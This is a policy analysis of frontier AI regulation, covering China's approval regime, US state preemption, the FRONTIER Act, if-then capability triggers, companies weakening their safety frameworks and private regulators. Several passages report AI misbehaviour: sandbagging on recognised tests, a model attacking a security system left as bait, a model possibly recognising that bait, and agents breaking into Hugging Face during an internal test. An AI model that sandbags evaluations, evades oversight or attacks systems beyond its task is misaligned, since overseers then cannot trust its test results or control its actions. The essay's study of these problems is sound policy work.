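China has its own approval process. Its rules for public chatbots and similar services took effect in August 2023 and require a security assessment, a filing about the algorithm, and content that upholds "core socialist values". Baidu's chatbot reportedly waited about six months for its assessment. Approvals then sped up. Eleven companies had approval by early September 2023, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

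China's developers nearly caught up with America's under these rules, so an approval process need not cripple an industry. But Abiri notes that Beijing dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft, apparently to help its companies compete. The rules mostly protect political control and apply to services offered to the public. They do not require the tests for catastrophic risk in American proposals, so Sacks can fairly say that China has not adopted the same constraints.

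#### Whether speed makes a country safer

Abiri argues that rushing gives rivals the same dangerous abilities a few months later, through published research, hired staff and theft, and leaves everyone less protected. A rule that made American developers guard their models' weights properly would prolong the American lead and keep the models away from criminals.

However, even a short lead can be valuable. The companies with early access to Mythos Preview used their head start to find flaws in important software. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, Chinese hackers might have found those flaws instead. This is the best evidence for Sacks's side. But defenders had that time because Anthropic kept the model from the public. A power to delay sales interferes mainly with being first to sell a model, not with being first to build one.

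Kahn adds that Congress could exempt models built for national security, though he thinks that would probably be a bad idea. He also points out that America won the Cold War with fairly strict rules for nuclear material. That may be a poor guide to AI, because private companies earn billions of dollars by releasing new AI models every few months, which they did not do with nuclear material.

Competition with China is therefore a strong argument against a slow licensing agency, but a weak one against audits, incident reports and security rules, which need not delay any model's release. It also weakens the case for waiting to regulate. If China is catching up, a month's delay would hurt America less now, when its lead is about six months, than after the lead has shrunk to two.

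Smaller countries have a different problem, which is that developers might leave rather than comply. Ritchie and colleagues warn that this could happen in Britain if it required something developers did not already do elsewhere, and that it would be less likely in the much larger EU market. OpenAI's chief executive threatened in 2023 to leave Europe over the AI Act, but the company still sells its models there. By August 2026 British officials were studying what losing access to American models would cost, partly because of the US government's decision to cut foreigners off from Fable 5, which involved no British rule.

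### One national rule or many state ones

American companies also object to obeying different AI laws in different states, and they want Congress to override those laws, which is called preemption. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, gives the usual arguments for preemption, which are that fifty sets of rules are harder to follow than one, particularly for startups, and that some states try to regulate what happens beyond their borders.

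The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure relies on CCIA's own assumptions.

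Most of those laws have little to do with frontier developers. Only three states have laws aimed at them, and the transparency requirements in all three are substantially the same, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Where the requirements differ, a company can usually follow the stricter one. For example, a company that meets New York's deadline for reporting incidents also meets California's. The objection would become more serious if thirty states passed laws and some contradicted each other.

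Bullock's better argument for a federal law is that states can't regulate developers well. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency clear power to write rules for them, so auditors may compete to be the least troublesome to the companies that pay them. In California, xAI can satisfy the law with a safety framework that says very little. If its leaders chose to, the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for both audits and frameworks.

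#### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove this moratorium, which would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing", as Bullock puts it. Until 2035, it would presumably have blocked every binding American law on frontier developers that now exists.

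The president then tried to get a similar result without Congress. A moratorium proposal had recently failed when the president signed the December executive order, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025). The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list states with "onerous" AI laws and withhold part of those states' remaining federal broadband money.

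An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has repeatedly made this objection, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Pressure may still have led Colorado to replace its AI law, which mainly concerned discrimination. The state did so in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. The order did not stop Illinois from passing its audit law.

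#### The three-year freeze

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that later became the FRONTIER Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In exchange, frontier developers would have had to meet federal transparency and audit requirements, which state attorneys general could have helped enforce. The draft would have raised annual funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would have run the scheme, from about $15 million to $100 million.

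Trahan's office said the three-year limit would force Congress to stay engaged. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that the draft turned the existing floor on state AI law "into a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Bullock thought the draft had the best federal framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good as written. He considered it reasonable to replace the three state laws on catastrophic risk with a stronger federal one, but the draft defined development so broadly that courts would probably strike down many other state laws too. As precedent, Bullock cites a Supreme Court case that struck down California's ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do. A state rule about selling chatbots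 might fall for the same reason if developers could obey it only by changing how they trained their models. The draft would also have blocked any laws states might have passed between 2027 and 2029, when Bullock expects the risks to be greater.

#### Why a freeze can amount to enforced delay

States have so far acted faster than Congress on this subject. California took about 12 months to bring SB 53 from a bill into force, and Congress has passed nothing comparable. A freeze on state laws therefore lengthens the response time, *R*, by removing the fastest route. Suppose a three-year freeze began in January 2027 and a new danger appeared that summer. A state that started work when the freeze ended, at California's pace, would have a law in force in January 2031. It might pass the law during the freeze, to take effect the day the freeze ended, but Congress could extend the freeze.

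Federal duties for developers may make up for the time lost to a freeze on state rules. Without them, as in the 2025 moratorium, developers have no binding rules in the meantime, and critics have good reason to call the result enforced delay. This is worse than waiting for evidence, because states cannot act on the evidence however strong it becomes. Anyone who opposes strict rules only because they seem premature should therefore want the freeze to end automatically when a serious danger appears.

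A freeze on state laws that imposes no federal duties on developers also makes it less likely that Congress will impose them later. The industry wants preemption more than anything else from Congress, and Trahan accepted it in June in exchange for audits and transparency rules. If Congress granted preemption without requiring anything in return, the companies would have little reason to accept duties later.

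Supporters of blocking state AI laws in advance can answer that a bad state law also takes time to undo and can affect the whole country, since developers rarely make a separate model for one state. That is a fair reason for Congress to overrule a particular law, but not to block laws that states haven't yet written.

The sponsors have since moved a long way towards their critics' position. The version of the FRONTIER Act they introduced in July would override far fewer state laws than the June draft, and it would explicitly preserve laws that protect minors. On 19 November, Trahan's office published a summary of a further revision that would adopt "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. The full text has not yet been published, and Democrats take control of the House in January.

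If federal law set only a minimum standard, states could still respond to a new danger as fast as they do now. But someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one. A state law that required reports within 24 hours but exempted more companies would be stricter in one way and weaker in another, and the courts might need years to decide whether it qualified. Companies would also still have to follow different laws in different states, which is what they asked Congress to end.

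## Rules that start light and tighten, or lapse

Many authors try to avoid choosing between strict rules now and strict rules later by proposing rules that change over time. A law can begin with light duties and add heavier ones, or begin with heavy duties that expire. Either way, the law must specify what triggers the change and who decides when the trigger has been met.

| Device | What sets off the change | Who decides | What follows |
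|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure first | Evidence of a danger | The legislature | A new, stricter law |
| If-then rule | A model reaches a stated capability | Whoever runs the test | A safeguard that the rule already names |
| Delegation | A threshold or test goes out of date | An agency | A new regulation under the old statute |
| Licensed private regulators | A regulator finds a fault, or turns out to be too lax | The private regulator, under government inspection | The developer fixes the fault, or the regulator loses its licence |
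| Sunset clause | A date | The legislature | The rule lapses unless legislators renew it |

### Disclosure first, binding duties later

Amodei's June 2026 essay defends legislating in stages. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 the risks were too unclear to target with strict duties. Companies would therefore first disclose their procedures, tests and incidents, and legislators would use that evidence to decide what a stricter law should target. By June 2026 he thought that law was due, mainly because of Mythos Preview. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which a regulator can ground. He thinks a later stage may need rules more like those for nuclear material, but does not want to write them yet.

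The plan assumes that disclosure will produce the evidence, but disclosure laws seem to have produced little of it. California's law had been in force for three months when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Winter and Bullock think that releasing a similar model without warning would probably have been legal. A government institute then measured the model's hacking ability. The public first heard of the break-in at Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself, and no law required OpenAI to publish as detailed an account as it did. California's officials may have learned something from the confidential summaries they receive about the risks of developers' internal use of their models, but Amodei's essay does not rely on those summaries.

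The evidence is just as good even though it came from elsewhere, so Amodei may still be right that binding rules are due. But the next danger might appear at a company that prefers not to disclose it. It is also early to judge these laws, since New York's has not yet taken effect.

Nothing in this plan forces the legislature to take the second step. When Anthropic wrote its first safety framework in 2023, it hoped that a model crossing a dangerous threshold would persuade governments to act. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that this had mostly not happened and that the US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness. Mythos changed attitudes two months later, but Congress still has not passed a law.

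*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a more detailed path. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need permission for some runs. They would also first share their own test results, then admit independent testers, and eventually need a regulator's authorisation to release high-risk models. At each stage, officials would gain the experience they need for the next. But the proposal has no fixed dates, so a government could stop at the first stage.

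### How an if-then rule works

An if-then rule sets the next step in advance. Bengio and colleagues describe if-then commitments as a key part of companies' safety frameworks, and Winter and Bullock suggest that regulators could use them too.

Suppose a law names a test of 20 recently discovered software flaws. If a model can turn at least 10 of them into working attacks, its developer must cut it off from the internet during training and, after release, offer its hacking skills only to vetted customers. Models that score lower stay under the ordinary rules.

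With so few tasks, luck can change the result. A model that would succeed on 60% of all such flaws, well above the trigger, scores below 10 about 13% of the time. Lowering the trigger to seven cuts that chance to less than 1%, but a model with a true success rate of only 35% would then set off the rule more often than not. A test with 200 tasks would nearly solve the problem, but 200 suitable flaws that the model had not seen in training may be hard to find.

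A model that recognises the test is harder to catch. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites evidence that frontier models can deliberately do worse on tests they recognise, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose the 60% model has a 50% chance of deliberately failing each task, independently of the others. Its chance of success on any one task falls to 30%. It then reaches the trigger of 10 about 5% of the time, and the lower trigger of seven only 39% of the time.

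Tests of behaviour can make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI gave its models very hard tasks and left the surrounding security system as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the bait in 56% of the tests, and a newer model, Astra, never did. Astra's result could mean that it behaves well or that it recognised the bait.

A rule could deal with doubt by requiring the safeguard unless the developer can show that the capability is absent. OpenAI did something like this in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable at hacking without definitive evidence that it was. Anthropic also chose caution when in doubt, but the doubt persisted. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models had arrived by the time the results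 were ready.

### A trigger that went off

Astra is also a case where a company's own if-then rule applies. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels of dangerous capability. "High" requires safeguards before release, and "Critical" requires them during development as well. A model is Critical at hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

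OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes the tests that followed. The model scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones. Experts also had Astra work on a hardened browser, and it found a way to run commands on the underlying computer. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

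The rule seems to have had an effect, although the break-in at Hugging Face also contributed. OpenAI held back its largest training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests, designed the safeguards and decided that they were sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, had noted that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI seems to have settled much of that response after the threshold was triggered. There is also a dispute about who does the testing. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in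 July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

Outside testers would help, but only if they had enough access. Mehta would count an hour of testing in full if the tester could examine the model's internals, and as a fifth of an hour if the tester could only send the model questions. Under these illustrative weights, 500 hours of testing by questions alone would count the same as 100 hours with access to the internals.

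Unclear wording in a rule can also cause trouble. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, a watchdog, argued that OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage, and that the company had not applied them. OpenAI rejected this reading but called its own wording "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported in February. California requires developers to follow their published frameworks, so a court might have to decide what ambiguous wording means. The Midas Project could not have raised the question if the framework had not been published. After the Hugging Face break-in, experts again doubted whether OpenAI had put these safeguards in place properly, Fortune (2026) reported in July.

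Mehta would replace most sudden triggers with rules that tighten gradually. A model's score would be its training compute multiplied by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how independently it acts and one for how many systems it can affect. Doubling both numbers would quadruple the score, and the developer would have to test the model more and isolate it more tightly. A perfectly isolated model would score zero, so Mehta sets a minimum for powerful models. That is wise, since developers can be wrong about isolation, as OpenAI was about its agents. A dangerous test result could still tighten the rules at once. The scheme is untested, and it would have the weaknesses of training compute as a measure.

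### How companies have moved their triggers

Companies can rewrite a trigger before it forces them to do anything. OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed it to release only models rated "medium" risk or below. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company said it would consider releasing high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar. The change for high-risk models is smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 framework measured the risk that remained after safeguards. The exception for rivals is a larger concession. The Decoder notes that OpenAI would adjust its requirements only if overall risk did not increase, but OpenAI itself would decide whether that condition was met.

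On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the first warning about Astra, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) dates most of the old framework to 2023. OpenAI presented the rewrite as a tightening, and the safeguards it announced that day were stricter.

Anthropic made a more obvious retreat in February 2026. It removed language implying that it would pause if it could not keep a model's risks acceptable. It also dropped a threshold for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, leaving a much higher one for AI that can fit two years of recent progress into one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences were so burdensome. Anthropic said that one company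 might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, and that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the levels that require them.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think honesty was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. The old policy already had an escape clause for when competitors lacked similar safeguards, and Anthropic kept its existing protections. METR's policy director was more worried, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites the director's fear of a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually without ever crossing a clear line.

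These cases fit a wider pattern. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and found that about 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated those commitments. Where a company had published an account of its changes, readers could not have precisely identified 64% of those changes from it. Google DeepMind, for instance, deleted "2x" from a threshold for accelerating AI research, while its announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

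The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments, and with those included, just under half of the changes weakened a commitment. Language models also did much of the coding, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes, a company may weaken its public promises without weakening its practice, or the reverse. Zhu's study still makes it hard to treat a framework as a fixed promise.

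A company could not change a statutory trigger alone, and because the statute would also bind its rivals, it would remove Anthropic's main reason for retreating. OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds that no developer could pass without showing adequate safeguards, but it did not specify the first threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Legislators can also move triggers, as the EU did when it postponed its high-risk duties.

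California requires a company to justify changes to its framework, but not to list them. Zhu would require companies to list every changed commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. This would add almost no burden. However, OpenAI now covers its legal duties in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. If other companies do the same, the law may never apply to their more ambitious promises.

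### Letting an agency update the rules

A legislature can instead set the aim and let an agency choose the numbers. When a threshold goes out of date, the agency publishes a draft, collects comments and issues a new regulation. Winter and Bullock use SB 1047's $100 million cost condition to show why this matters. A few months after legislators passed the bill, DeepSeek released R1. The final training run for R1's base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. California would have needed a new bill to change the $100 million figure. Earlier drafts had let a regulator update the definition, but legislators probably added the fixed figure to reassure startups.

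Regulators with the power to change a rule may be slow to use it, as the European Commission has been with its compute threshold. The power can also be too narrow. Officials could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but not lower them, so they could not extend the law to a small model that turned out to be dangerous.

An agency also needs people who understand the technology. Winter and Bullock report that private pay can be orders of magnitude higher than government salaries, and that Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart. The agency needs independence too, because an official whom the president can dismiss may set a threshold to suit the president.

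American courts may also intervene. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political significance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. But in 2025 it upheld an agency's broad power to set the fees that subsidise phone and internet service, because Congress had given enough guidance. So Congress could probably let an agency adjust a compute threshold if the statute said so plainly. An agency would have a weaker legal case if it stretched a law about models to cover teams of AI agents.

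### Private regulators that compete

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set the results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. The regulators would compete for developers' business, and each could design its own tests and change them quickly. The government would inspect the regulators and withdraw the licences of bad ones. Amodei considers this an acceptable alternative to a government agency, and the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be one version of it.

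Developers would have a reason to choose a lenient regulator, and when disasters are rare, the government could not identify a lenient regulator by its results. Suppose the government's limit is one catastrophe for every 1,000 years that a developer operates. Five developers would together operate for 50 years in a decade. Even if their regulator let the risk rise to ten times the limit, there would be a 60% chance of no catastrophe in that decade.

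The government would therefore have to inspect the regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise that private regulators were supposed to supply. Winter and Bullock support the basic idea but note that the leading proposals all depend on a highly competent government office. The government might also hesitate to close a bad regulator if only one other could take over its clients.

### Review dates and sunset clauses

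A review clause requires officials to reconsider a rule by a certain date, but the rule continues if they do nothing. A sunset clause ends the rule unless the legislature votes to renew it. Sunset clauses appeal to people who fear being stuck with a bad law, because they make it less risky to act before much is known.

Experience suggests that sunset clauses can let temporary rules become permanent or needed rules lapse. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It passed a federal ban on assault weapons in 1994 and let it lapse ten years later, although supporters still thought it necessary. If a needed AI law comes up for renewal every three years and has an 80% chance of being renewed each time, it has about a 51% chance of surviving three renewals.

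Expiry dates in an AI law would probably work best for the specific tests and numbers, which will go out of date anyway. Duties to report incidents, and the agency itself, could continue. Mehta proposes reviewing his own reporting scheme at least once a year, with a faster route for urgent changes. That pace seems sensible when new models appear every few months.

### Building the state's capacity first

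Winter and Bullock's "radical optionality" postpones most strict duties while the government learns. They would have the government start by collecting information. The Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. They also want audits, security standards for model weights, a larger federal testing centre, and a reserve of private experts whom officials could call on in an emergency. Whistleblower protection would cover anyone who tells the government about a serious danger, whereas California's frontier law protects only staff who work on catastrophic risks.

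They take seriously the objection that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. In response, they favour powers that are hard to abuse, such as testing and gathering information, and want elected officials to supervise the agency. They left broader emergency powers out of the programme because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its opponents. As an example, they cite the government's dispute with Anthropic over a military contract, in which officials seemed to be using such powers to punish the company.

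Because of this caution, the government would learn about a dangerous model through the programme but gain no new way to stop it. In June 2026 the government improvised with export controls, and it might do the same again if it had better information but still no proper procedure.

Winter and Bullock also do not specify what evidence would justify moving from preparation to regulation. They want regulation if the need for it "becomes clear", but people could disagree indefinitely about whether it has. They published the essay thirteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Amodei considers Mythos Preview clear evidence, but they mention it mainly as a reason to protect whistleblowers. A deadline for Congress to vote on stricter rules would improve the programme, even if Congress voted no.

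### The case for approval before release

Supporters of mandatory approval think all these devices put the burden of proof on the wrong party. Under each, a developer can release a model until somebody shows that a trigger has been met, and the developer has good reason to doubt it. If the developer needed permission, it would have to produce convincing evidence of safety, and an unclear result would delay the release. Supporters add that regulators of aircraft and medicines did not wait for a mature science of safety, and that their demands helped create one.

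Requiring approval is a good answer to companies that move their own triggers, and it gives developers a strong reason to pay for better tests. But someone still has to set and update the standard, hire the testers and defend the decisions in court. Approval before release would also not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Requiring permission before training could cover that danger, but the regulator would have to judge a model that did not yet exist.

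Unclear test results are the hardest for a regulator to handle. Anthropic could not determine whether its own models were dangerous in biology, despite knowing them better than any regulator would. An agency in the same position would have to block nearly every new model or approve some without good evidence that they were safe.
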